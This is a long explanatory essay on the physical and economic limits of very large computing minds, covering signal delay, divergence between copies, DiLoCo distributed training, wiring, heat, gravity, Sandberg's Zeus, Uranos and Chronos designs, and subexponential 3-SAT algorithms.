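A mind that doesn't slow down will do most of its thinking between messages. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that groups in this position drift apart. Cannell applies what amounts to the delay ratio to whole societies, with a neuron's cycle as the step time. In early human history, a message might take months to cross a continent, which gives a ratio of more than 10⁹. Local groups developed new ideas and habits faster than these could spread, so dialects became languages and groups became separate cultures.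 The Indo-European languages, for instance, diverged over five or six thousand years.

Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, a ratio of about 10². Cannell thinks that cultures are now converging, but concedes that this is hard to measure. Faster minds would raise the ratio again, to about 10⁸ for minds a million times faster than people, which Cannell likens to the age before the telegraph. Minds a billion times faster would raise it to about 10¹¹, a hundred times the prehistoric figure. Cannell concludes that a strong singleton, global governments and modern markets would then be unlikely or impossible.

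The ratio measures how much opportunity copies have to diverge, but identical copies need not diverge. Two copies of a program that receive the same inputs in the same order, and use no random numbers, stay identical for ever without exchanging messages. However, copies are useful mainly because they do different work, so their memories would differ almost from the start. Their beliefs would differ too, though they could reconcile these by pooling their evidence.

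Copies of a mind differ most from cultures in how they can preserve their aims. A culture has no master copy of its values, and each generation learns them imperfectly from the last, so changes accumulate. A software mind could store its aims as data and check them for errors. If three copies of a bit each have a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote among them gives the wrong result only about three times in a trillion. Distance doesn't weaken this protection, because each half of the mind can keep all three copies nearby.

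But no error check can guarantee that the halves will interpret the same aims in the same way. An aim such as protecting people depends on what counts as a person, and halves that learn separately may come to disagree about that, much as religious groups with the same scripture have split over its meaning. If the aims are mixed in with everything else the mind has learned, further learning could also change them directly. Even identical aims can conflict, for example if each half wants to ensure its own survival and there is too little fuel for both.

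Cannell's comparison with cultures therefore fits minds that keep learning their aims from those around them. It is much weaker for copies whose aims are fixed, clear and the same from every location. Whether aims stay the same greatly affects the marginal return on distant matter. Half of a mind can still do useful work with outdated beliefs, but if it has different aims, it may do nothing for the rest of the mind or compete with it, and the return on the matter used to build it could then be negative.

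### Coherent and incoherent Dyson minds

Curtis and colleagues think a "Dyson Mind", their name for a machine intelligence around a giant black hole, could be either coherent or incoherent. In a coherent one, the parts stay bound together as a single entity. This would require extraordinary continuity of purpose, because the swarm of computers takes tens of thousands of years to build. An incoherent one would be more like an ecosystem, in which clusters of computers and cultural lineages cooperate or compete and share little more than a basic way of communicating. It might still show collective intelligence, as an ant colony or humanity does, but one part might broadcast the swarm's location when the rest wanted to hide.

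A swarm can combine the two types. A coherent mind could set aside part of itself to run as an ecosystem. A swarm that nobody designed could also become coherent, since its members probably have to coordinate anyway to avoid collisions.

Curtis and colleagues suggest that a coherent mind may have no maximum size if its organisation can adapt to ever-growing delays. This is a demanding condition, and they don't offer a design that meets it at every scale. Layers that run at different speeds might preserve common aims and knowledge over very long distances, but they can't make new information arrive any sooner. The accelerating expansion of the universe also sets a limit, since parts of the mind in galaxies that could no longer exchange signals would share only what they already had in common.

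Whether a swarm counts as one mind depends on the test. Requiring its parts to agree constantly about the present is too strict, because the human brain would fail. Requiring only that they share aims is too weak, because two strangers who want the same candidate to win an election are not one mind.

Takahashi defines an agent's boundary by which sensors and machinery it controls, so a swarm of any size could be one agent. Takahashi also cites integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which an experience is unified only if the parts that produce it share information. If that is right, a swarm might have unified experiences, but it could act on them only as fast as its parts could communicate. A mind's own sense of unity may not establish that it is unified, since Sandberg notes that people still experience their minds as unitary after losing the corpus callosum, the bundle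 of fibres that joins the brain's two halves.

A more practical test is how long an outsider has to wait for a single answer. Someone who asks A and B a new question at noon and wants replies by 12:05 may get two different answers. By 12:30 the two halves have had time to confer and can give the same one. They therefore act as one mind on questions that can wait an hour, but not on those that can wait only minutes. A swarm one parsec in radius would be one mind only for questions that can wait for years. Promises are an exception, because A can commit B immediately if they agreed beforehand to honour each other's promises.

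### Rare synchronisation in AI training

Nobody has built a mind with delays of minutes between its parts, but AI developers have measured what happens when copies of a model learn separately and seldom communicate. In standard training, all the groups of chips combine their results at every step. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), several identical copies of a model train on different data for a set number of steps. They then average their changes, update the shared model and start again from the result. The copies' parameters diverge between exchanges, even though they all have the same fixed aim of predicting text better.

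In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues compared this with standard training for models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) and Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) test versions in which the replicas exchange the model one piece at a time.

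| Study | Model | Steps between exchanges | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* | 1 billion parameters | 30 | Loss of 2.48 against 2.49 |
| Charles and colleagues | 35 million, 8 replicas | 30 | Loss 3.9% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion, 8 replicas | 30 | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion, 4 replicas | 30 | Loss 0.29% higher |
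| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion, 2 replicas | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 5 billion, 8 replicas | 24 for each piece | Average text score of 69.8 against 70.1 |

The comparison slightly understates the harm from separation, because DiLoCo's way of applying the changes improves training even with a single replica, which has no others to drift from. At 10 billion parameters, the loss is about 0.5 per cent higher with four replicas than with one. Charles and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that, from five steps upwards, the loss rose with the interval, but less in larger models.

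Other results are less favourable. According to the Google team, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) found a version of DiLoCo worse than standard training from the first phase on. That study also notes that researchers have mostly compared losses and seldom checked how well the models do at practical tasks after further training. The Google team did check, with mixed results. After the same further training, its DiLoCo model scored 18.6 against 21.4 on a knowledge test, but 35.4 against 23.8 on a mathematics test.

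The method also works for larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet, using about 17 groups of chips at a time. Each group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then took about 70 seconds to exchange heavily compressed changes, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, went about 38 minutes (100 steps) between exchanges, but its model had only 10 billion parameters and each exchange took over eight minutes.

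Lidin and colleagues had no identical model trained in the standard way to compare with theirs. Their model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, their model scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. These scores make a severe loss of quality unlikely, but a small loss could have gone undetected.

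*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* treats training as a version of the CAP choice. Standard training puts consistency first, so one failed chip can stall a whole cluster. In the Google design, the replicas keep working and a central program merges whatever they send. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight replicas, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for standard training that could drop failed groups of chips and continue.

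When the chips ran at different speeds, the team tried merging as soon as any one replica reported. The average score on image tasks fell to 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the program waited for all eight replicas. Allowing up to one extra step for others to report raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Later designs relax agreement further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps disagreement between replicas low without requiring exact agreement, while in *Agora* (2026) the replicas average only a small fraction of their parameters. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training. It needed 27 per cent fewer exchanges than DiLoCo for the same performance, but the paper leaves longer intervals to future work.

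These intervals already match the signal delays across a planetary system. The Covenant-72B run went 20 minutes between exchanges, long enough for a signal to reach a point 10 light-minutes away and return. Suppose replicas with that run's 40-second steps sat on opposite sides of the Earth's orbit and paused at each exchange for the 16.6 minutes their messages took to cross. To spend 95 per cent of their time working, they would have to train for about 470 steps between exchanges, not far beyond the 300 that Charles and colleagues tested on smaller models. With the 0.8-second steps that Charles and colleagues estimate for a 10-billion-parameter model, the replicas would need about 24,000 steps.

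Interstellar delays are far longer than any tested. The one-parsec swarm has a crossing time of 6.5 years, so replicas with 40-second steps would have to train for about 100 million steps between exchanges, over 300,000 times the longest interval tested. The whole Covenant-72B run took well over 100,000 steps, so each replica could complete hundreds of such runs before receiving an update from the others.

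Replicas could avoid the pauses by training while the messages travelled, but they would then merge changes that the others had made long before. In the Google tests, the updates arrived two steps late. They would arrive about 25 steps late across the Earth's orbit and about five million steps late across the one-parsec swarm. The swarm could reduce that delay to about 2,400 steps by learning more slowly, with each replica taking only one step a day.

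## How much added matter goes to wiring, cooling and support

Only part of each kilogram added to a large computer does computing. The rest carries signals, removes heat or supports the structure, and its share grows as the machine gets larger. This overhead reduces throughput and memory, so it matters even to a mind that doesn't care about delay.

### Wiring

Sandberg uses geometry to derive how the volume of wiring grows with size. Suppose each node in a sphere of radius r has a fixed number of long links, all equally thick. The numbers of nodes and links both grow as r³. The length of each link grows in proportion to r, so the total volume of the links grows as r⁴. However thin the links are, they take up more room than the nodes once the sphere is large enough.

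In Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus, the long links take up about 2,200 times as much volume as the nodes. Each node occupies 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres and has about a hundred links, one of them long. Every link joins two nodes, so there is half a long link per node. A long link is about a tenth of a micrometre thick and 12,000 kilometres long on average, which gives it a volume of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres per node.

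In Sandberg's design for Zeus, links fill 99.95 per cent of the volume. The nodes sit at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and the links run through the interior. The layer of nodes is only 1,350 metres thick on a sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius.

Sandberg's count of the nodes doesn't fit these volumes. The layer contains 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, enough for about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, but Sandberg gives 5 × 10³⁷, a billion times too many. At one step per picosecond, the nodes take about 5 × 10⁴⁰ steps per second in total instead of Sandberg's 10⁴⁹. (Each node could hold many smaller processors working in parallel, which would raise the number of operations.)

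With the same nodes and links, the share of a sphere left for nodes depends on its size.

| Radius | Share of volume in nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 80% |
| 4 km | 50% |
| 100 km | 4% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% |
| 9,000 km | 0.045% |

Once the sphere is much wider than a few kilometres, doubling its width takes eight times the matter but makes room for only four times the nodes, because the layer stays 1,350 metres thick. A thousand times the matter therefore supports a hundred times the nodes. Each added kilogram supports about two thirds as many nodes as the current average per kilogram, and that average falls as the sphere grows.

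Once links fill most of the sphere, their volume grows as the volume of the nodes to the power 1.5. In monkeys and apes, white matter volume grows more slowly, as grey matter volume to the power 1.18, perhaps because each neuron in a larger brain has fewer long connections.

A designer can also use fewer long links. If only one node in a hundred had one, the links would take up 22 times the volume of the nodes instead of 2,200 times. Messages could also hop between neighbours until they arrive, as in the galaxy-wide cloud of tiny computers that *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes. Hopping removes the need for long links, but Bilardi and Preparata's argument about crowded links then applies, and heavy traffic slows down as the machine grows. Linking every pair of nodes directly would make the number of links grow as r⁶ and their volume as r⁷.

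### Heat

Erasing a bit produces heat. Setting a register to zero leaves it with one possible state where it had two, and since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy as the register loses. The minimum heat, known as the Landauer limit, is

kT ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. It comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin (K), close to the temperature of empty space.

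Existing computers are far from the limit. According to *Bit operations*, a post on the astronomer Greg Laughlin's website, supercomputers became about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years and would reach the limit in roughly another fifty at that rate, which implies that they were using around 30 million times the minimum energy. Even at the limit, a dense, fast machine would overheat. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second. At room temperature it would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

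Heat also limits size, because a ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If each cubic metre gives off P watts, a ball of radius R produces (4/3)πR³P watts. Its surface radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that the ball can have without exceeding temperature T:

R = 3σT⁴/P.

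*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this at 3,600 K, about the highest temperature at which any molecular material stays solid. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the upper end for processor chips, the ball can be at most 29 centimetres in radius. At the power density of a human brain, it can be 2 kilometres. Sandberg's earlier review suggests that 600 to 1,000 K is more realistic for molecular machinery, which would make the maximum radius far smaller because it scales with the fourth power of temperature.

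| Highest temperature | 100 watts per cubic centimetre | Power density of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 K | 29 cm | 2 km |
| 1,000 K | 1.7 mm | 12 m |
| 600 K | 0.2 mm | 1.5 m |

A ball the size of the Earth could give off only about five watts per cubic metre, even at 3,600 K.

Pumping coolant through the interior allows a larger machine, but the pipes take up room. Imagine a spherical surface of radius R inside the machine. All the heat produced within it has to pass through it. If a square metre of pipe, measured across the flow, carries X watts, then a volume V of computing hardware needs PV/X square metres of pipe. The surface has an area of only 4πR², so

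V ≤ 4πR²X/P.

Dividing by the ball's total volume gives a computing share of at most 3X/(PR), which falls as 1/R. Doubling the width again takes eight times the matter but allows only about four times the computing hardware.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works this out for quantum-dot logic, a proposed technology that would give off about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, with pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. In a ball one kilometre in radius, computing hardware takes up about 0.5 per cent of the volume. (The post gives 0.1 per cent, which doesn't match its own equation.)

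The heat still has to leave the surface, and a bare sphere is the worst shape for this. Sandberg therefore suggests a ring of large radiator sails in orbit, with pipes running down to the ground, but the sails add more matter that does no computing.

### Running slowly to stay cool

Reversible computing can reduce the need for cooling, because it wastes less energy on each step when it runs more slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* models heat output as proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine running at about 3 per cent of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat.

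Running quantum-dot logic at 3 per cent of full speed raises the radius of the largest ball that can be passively cooled at 3,600 K from just under 500 metres to just under 500 kilometres. The larger ball has a billion times the volume, so it does about 30 million times as much computing in total, although each kilogram does only 3 per cent as much. Slowing down is still worthwhile for a mind with matter to spare, because a ball of that size would melt at full speed.

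Slowing the hardware down can increase the output of a ball that stays the same size. In the one-kilometre ball with coolant pipes, each piece of hardware running at 3 per cent of its original speed gives off a thousandth of the heat, so far fewer pipes are needed. The computing share rises from 0.5 to 86 per cent, and the ball holds about 180 times as much hardware. Despite the lower speed, it does between five and six times as much computing as before.

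But the larger, slower machine is less unified. Light takes a thousand times as long to cross the 500-kilometre ball as the 500-metre one, but each step takes only 32 times as long, so the delay ratio rises about 32-fold. Each region that stays synchronised can be 32 times as wide, but the machine contains about 32,000 times as many such regions.

Even a reversible computer produces some heat. Sandberg cites a proof that a reversible machine can carry out any computation with a modest increase in time and memory. But correcting an error means turning several possible wrong states into one right one, which erases information. Dealing with an unpredictable world also erases information, since a machine can't free up memory by undoing its observations.

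Errors make even a passive store of memory produce heat. Sandberg's formula includes thermal errors, which become much rarer as the store gets colder, and errors from causes such as cosmic rays, which don't. In Sandberg's example, each bit suffers a non-thermal error about once every 12 days. At that rate, if the store is as dense as molecular memory could be, a passively cooled ball could be only about 300 metres in radius, at a best temperature of around 475 K. The error rate is only an illustration, and better shielding would allow a larger store. Zeus has a shield for this reason, and the shield adds to the matter that does no computing.

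Sending messages also produces heat that Zeus must radiate away. Sandberg sets its temperature at 4 K, so its surface can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations. With the corrected number of nodes, Zeus has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ links. If the energy in every signal turned into heat, each link could carry only about 70 bits per second on average, while each node takes a trillion steps in that second. Sandberg expects a well-designed machine to recover most of that energy, so the real limit should be much higher. But any heat from messages reduces the amount Zeus can release by erasing bits.

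### Gravity

A solid computer also has to support its own weight. The pressure at the centre of a ball with uniform density ρ is

p = 2πGρ²R²/3,

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimates that the carbon bonds in diamond fail at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ newtons per square metre, or 1.6 million atmospheres. A diamond ball reaches this pressure at its centre when its radius is about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat more than the Earth's. Zeus is just below the limit.

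To grow further, the computer has to become less dense. Halving the density allows twice the radius and, since the volume is eight times as large, four times the mass. The radius therefore grows with the square root of the mass, instead of the cube root as it does at constant density. With a hundred times the mass, the machine is ten times as wide and signals take ten times as long to cross it. If the density could stay the same, both would increase only 4.6 times.

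By this rule, a computer with the mass of Jupiter would have about a third the density of water and a radius of about 115,000 kilometres, 1.6 times Jupiter's. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the light material is as strong as solid diamond.

Stronger materials would only postpone the problem. A ball becomes a black hole if it fits inside its Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², which is proportional to its mass M. To avoid this, its average density must stay below a limit that is inversely proportional to the square of its mass. A ball as dense as diamond would reach that limit at a radius of about 210 million kilometres, even if nothing could crush it.

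Sandberg lists other ways to hold up a very heavy machine. It could spin, its parts could carry electric charges that repel one another, or streams of magnetic pellets, fired upwards and caught again, could push against the layers above. Each method needs equipment or energy that does no computing, and charged parts would attract particles of the opposite charge from space. A swarm doesn't need this support because its parts orbit instead of resting on one another.

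### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Uranos, Sandberg's swarm around a Sun-like star, has no solid links between its nodes. Sandberg assumes nodes like those in Zeus and sets aside 1 per cent of the mass for collecting energy. The remaining matter is enough for 2 × 10³³ nodes if it is as dense as diamond, or 6 × 10³³ if it is as dense as water. Sandberg gives 10³⁹, which is at least 100,000 times too many.

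With the corrections, Uranos has at least 35,000 times as many nodes as Zeus, rather than twenty times as many, and 2,000 times as many per kilogram, because nearly all of Zeus consists of links. This somewhat overstates Uranos's advantage, since Sandberg allows no mass for its transmitters, receivers or steering.

Chronos, the third design, is a ball of matter denser than a neutron star. Its builders would bring together the stars of a globular cluster, eject half of them and squeeze the rest, about 250,000 solar masses, into a sphere 100 kilometres in radius. Its parts would switch as fast as nuclear reactions, about once every 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.

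The table uses the corrected figures for nodes and memory. At Sandberg's density for molecular memory, Zeus's layer of nodes holds about 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits, not 10⁴⁷, and Uranos holds well under the 10⁵² bits that Sandberg gives.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | 5 × 10³⁵ kg |
| Nodes | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³³ or more | parts of one or a few bits each |
| Memory in bits | 7 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ or more | up to 5 × 10⁶¹ |
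| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Bits erased per second per kilogram | 3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Delay ratio | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos is the smallest of the three and has by far the highest delay ratio, because its parts are so fast. It erases the most bits in total, but fewer per kilogram than Uranos, because all its heat has to leave through a small surface. It would use up the other half of the cluster as fuel within about a million years.

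Chronos probably can't exist. A body of that mass has a Schwarzschild radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so a 100-kilometre sphere would collapse into a black hole. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent the collapse, but Sandberg's formula for spinning bodies requires so much angular momentum that the surface would have to move thousands of times faster than light. Sandberg also mentions spreading the mass over many smaller spheres in orbit around one another, which would remove heat better but lengthen delays.

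Zeus can erase only one bit for every 200 million steps its nodes take. Uranos has enough power to erase about four bits per step at the lower node count, but it would lose that margin if each node contained many processors.

Some of Zeus's handicap comes from its operating temperature. With a fixed radiating surface, the number of bits a machine can erase per second rises as T³, because the heat the surface can radiate rises as T⁴ while the heat per bit rises only as T. At 300 K, Zeus could erase about 600,000 times as many bits per second as at 4 K, but it would need nearly 50 million times the power, so each bit would take more energy.

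### The best size and temperature around a star

Wright works out the same trade-off for computers that surround a star. While a swarm catches only a little of the starlight, each new panel adds almost as much power as the last. As the swarm thickens, its panels start to shade one another. If they orbit at random, panels with the total area of a complete shell catch 63 per cent of the light, and twice as many catch 86 per cent.

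When the swarm catches nearly all the star's light, more matter helps only by making it larger and therefore cooler. Its power is fixed, so the number of bits it can erase per second is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is its temperature. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the swarm's radius, while its area, and so its mass, grows as the square of the radius. The rate of computing therefore rises only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent to the rate, and doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. Each added kilogram contributes a quarter of the average computing per kilogram, a steeper fall than wiring or coolant pipes cause. Wright therefore expects swarms to be small and hot.

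Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepts these scalings but questions whether mass is what a long-lived civilisation would run short of. If energy is scarcer, the civilisation should compute where it is cold, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is thirty times lower at 10 K than at 300 K. Refrigerating a machine near its star would not give the same saving. Even an ideal refrigerator uses 29 joules to move each joule of heat from 10 K to surroundings at 300 K, which exactly cancels the gain. The machine has to move outwards, where it can stay cold without refrigeration.

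Cold radiators have to be very large, because the heat each square metre gives off is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Garrett considers film that weighs 5 grams per square metre, a weight solar sails have already achieved, and uses the same sheet to collect starlight and radiate heat. The table gives distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

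| Temperature | Distance from a Sun-like star | Light time from the star | Bits erased per joule, relative to 300 K | Film per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.9 AU | 7 minutes | 1 | 5 milligrams |
| 30 K | 86 AU | 12 hours | 10 | 54 grams |
| 12 K | 540 AU | 3 days | 25 | 2.1 kilograms |

Cooling a computer from 300 K to 12 K lets it erase 25 times as many bits per joule, but radiating the same power then takes about 390,000 times as much film. Each kilogram of film therefore supports about a 16,000th as much erasing. At 12 K, the film needed to radiate humanity's present power use would have about a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. The film for the Sun's whole output would have 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter, not counting the computers.

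Garrett concedes that nobody can know in advance whether mass or energy is the tighter limit. The cold option is more attractive around dim stars, where the same temperatures occur much closer to the star. It is least attractive for a mind whose parts need to communicate, because moving from 300 K out to 12 K makes messages between distant panels take about 600 times as long.

A swarm also needs constant steering to avoid collisions, although Curtis and colleagues note that light pressure may be enough to steer small panels without fuel. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) reports the astronomer Brian Lacki's estimate that collisions in an abandoned swarm begin after roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's sky that it covers. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, that is ten years for a swarm that covers a tenth of the sky and one year for a complete one. Garrett's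 smallest detectable halo, at about 550 AU, covers only a five-millionth of the sky, so the same rule gives more than 60 billion years. At a given distance, a swarm that covers more of the sky to catch more light would therefore begin colliding sooner if steering stopped.

In one proposal, constant rebuilding is part of the design. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams, Darryl Seligman and Khaya Klanot, *On the Energetics of Large-Scale Computation using Astronomical Resources*, which imagines a computer made from the dust that an ageing giant star blows off. The star would supply the power and the carbon and silicate grains. Its wind would carry the grains into place, where they would assemble into tiny devices that communicate by radio.

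According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the best radius for such a cloud is 220 AU, with a temperature of 150 to 200 K and about the mass of the Earth. It could process up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, nearly 40,000 times as many as Uranos can erase, with less than a twentieth of the mass. Most of that advantage comes from the star, which would have to be thousands of times brighter than the Sun to keep a cloud of that size that warm. A signal would take about 30 hours to get from the centre to the edge.

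The wind that builds the cloud also carries it away, so the whole computer would need replacing about every 300 years. The star stays in this phase for around 10,000 years, so keeping one Earth mass of dust computing throughout would use more than thirty Earth masses.

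## When falling returns would stop expansion

Delay, wiring and cooling reduce how much computing each added kilogram provides. The value of that computing can also fall, even in a machine with no delay or overhead.

### The price of looking further ahead

Suppose a mind plans by checking every possible sequence of actions, with b options at each step. There are b^d sequences of d steps, so a budget of C operations, at one per sequence, reaches a depth of

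d = log C / log b.

With ten options per step, a billion times more hardware lets the mind look nine steps further ahead. With 35 options, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, the same increase adds fewer than six steps. Going from a one-kilogram computer to one with the mass of Jupiter adds 27 steps with ten options per step.

In a machine of M kilograms, the next kilogram adds about 1/(M ln b) steps. If each step of foresight is worth v and each kilogram costs k, the machine should stop growing at

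M = v / (k ln b).

Suppose one more step is worth as much as a trillion kilograms cost to acquire. At b = 10, the best size is about 430 billion kilograms. If matter becomes a billion times cheaper, the best size becomes a billion times larger, although the owner gets only nine more steps for it. Logarithmic returns therefore don't fix a size at which expansion stops. The stopping point depends on the price of matter, which Bostrom expects to fall very low once an agent can build self-copying probes. (The formula also treats the fortieth step of foresight as no less valuable than the first. If the world is hard to predict that far ahead, growth should stop sooner.)

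A better search method may help more than adding a vast amount of matter. If a new method leaves about three options to check at each step instead of ten, the same hardware can search about twice as many steps ahead. With the old method, a machine that already searched 20 steps ahead would need around 10²⁰ times the hardware to do the same.

### Small advantages and good approximations

Some critics have concluded from similar arithmetic that extra computing would achieve little. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen, in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that the AI could copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing when the AI could acquire more.

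Gwern's central objection is that a small gain in performance can decide a contest. Based on chess ratings, the 2016 version of the program Komodo would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If draws are ignored, that gives it a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages also compound, so an edge of 1 per cent a year grows into a 2.7-fold lead after a century and a 21,000-fold lead after a thousand years.

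The value of a hardware advantage depends on how closely matched the rivals are. Suppose two chess players start out equal, and each tenfold increase in hardware allows one more step of search, which adds 100 points to a player's rating. If one player gets ten times the hardware, its expected score rises from 50 to 64 per cent. With a billion times the hardware, its expected score reaches 99.4 per cent, so a second billionfold increase can add at most 0.6 percentage points. If both players expand equally, their expected scores stay at 50 per cent.

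Minds with rivals may keep expanding despite falling returns. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg describes how a firm in a winner-take-all market can have good reason to pay for more speed than would otherwise be efficient, because doing so may drive out slower competitors. A mind without rivals would not have this reason to keep expanding.

Gwern also argues that the hardest possible cases are a poor guide to the problems people need to solve. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. People can also change a problem to make it easier, as when a warehouse puts barcode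 tags on its floor instead of giving its robots better vision.

These examples are good evidence that a mind of modest size can do well at hard problems. They are much weaker evidence that an enormous mind should grow further, and the approximate route is evidence against it, because a planet-sized computer could shorten that route by no more than 0.0474 per cent. Gwern mentions shipping companies that would value a saving of 1 or 2 per cent because their margins are thin, but at some point the saving is too small to pay for the hardware. In a fable that closes the essay, a worm defends larger brains on the grounds that growth is worthwhile as long as returns stay positive. But the returns must also exceed the value of the resources used.

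The fable draws on the history of brains. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats. Gwern thinks each added neuron surely brought diminishing returns, yet humans remade the planet. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. Part of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from greater numbers and from language, which lets knowledge accumulate, and a species that already has language can't gain it again. But Yudkowsky is very sceptical that humans have crossed every important threshold of this kind.

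### Hard problems after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of the pessimism about hardware rests on the belief that hard problems need exponential time, and the theory behind that belief changed in October 2026. The standard test case is 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value specified for it. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition.

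Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It says that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If this is true, doubling a machine's hardware would add at most about 1/c variables to the largest problem it could handle, however big the machine was.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^(n/√log n), with an unspecified constant in the exponent.

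This changes the return to hardware only slightly. If the constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, doubling the hardware adds about √log n variables instead of one, which is between four and five at a million variables and between six and seven at a trillion. The table shows what a billion times more hardware would add to a problem of a million variables at several running times, again ignoring constants.

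| Steps needed | Added by a billion times more hardware | Status for 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 30 variables | exhaustive search |
| 2^(n/√log n) | about 140 variables | possible, as the 2026 algorithms prove |
| 2^√n | about 61,000 variables | impossible if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds |
| n³ | 999 million variables | impossible unless P = NP |

The Satisfiability Hypothesis dates from 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it holds exactly when no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above zero. They still consider it plausible and show that it can replace the refuted hypothesis in the usual kind of proof that a problem is hard. If it is true, the size of the largest worst-case problem a machine can solve grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of its hardware.

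P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It remains open, as Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. If P equals NP, more hardware could bring far better returns on these problems than anyone now expects, but only if the power is small. A billion times more hardware can handle a problem a thousand times as large if a problem of size n takes n³ steps, but only 23 per cent larger if it takes n¹⁰⁰ steps.

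The new algorithms have no practical use, even for a giant mind. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type could offer any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. Chronos, the largest of Sandberg's imagined computers, would hold about 2^205 bits, so it couldn't store a problem that large. Fortnow expects the new method will never beat the solvers people already use, which learn a new rule from each dead end.

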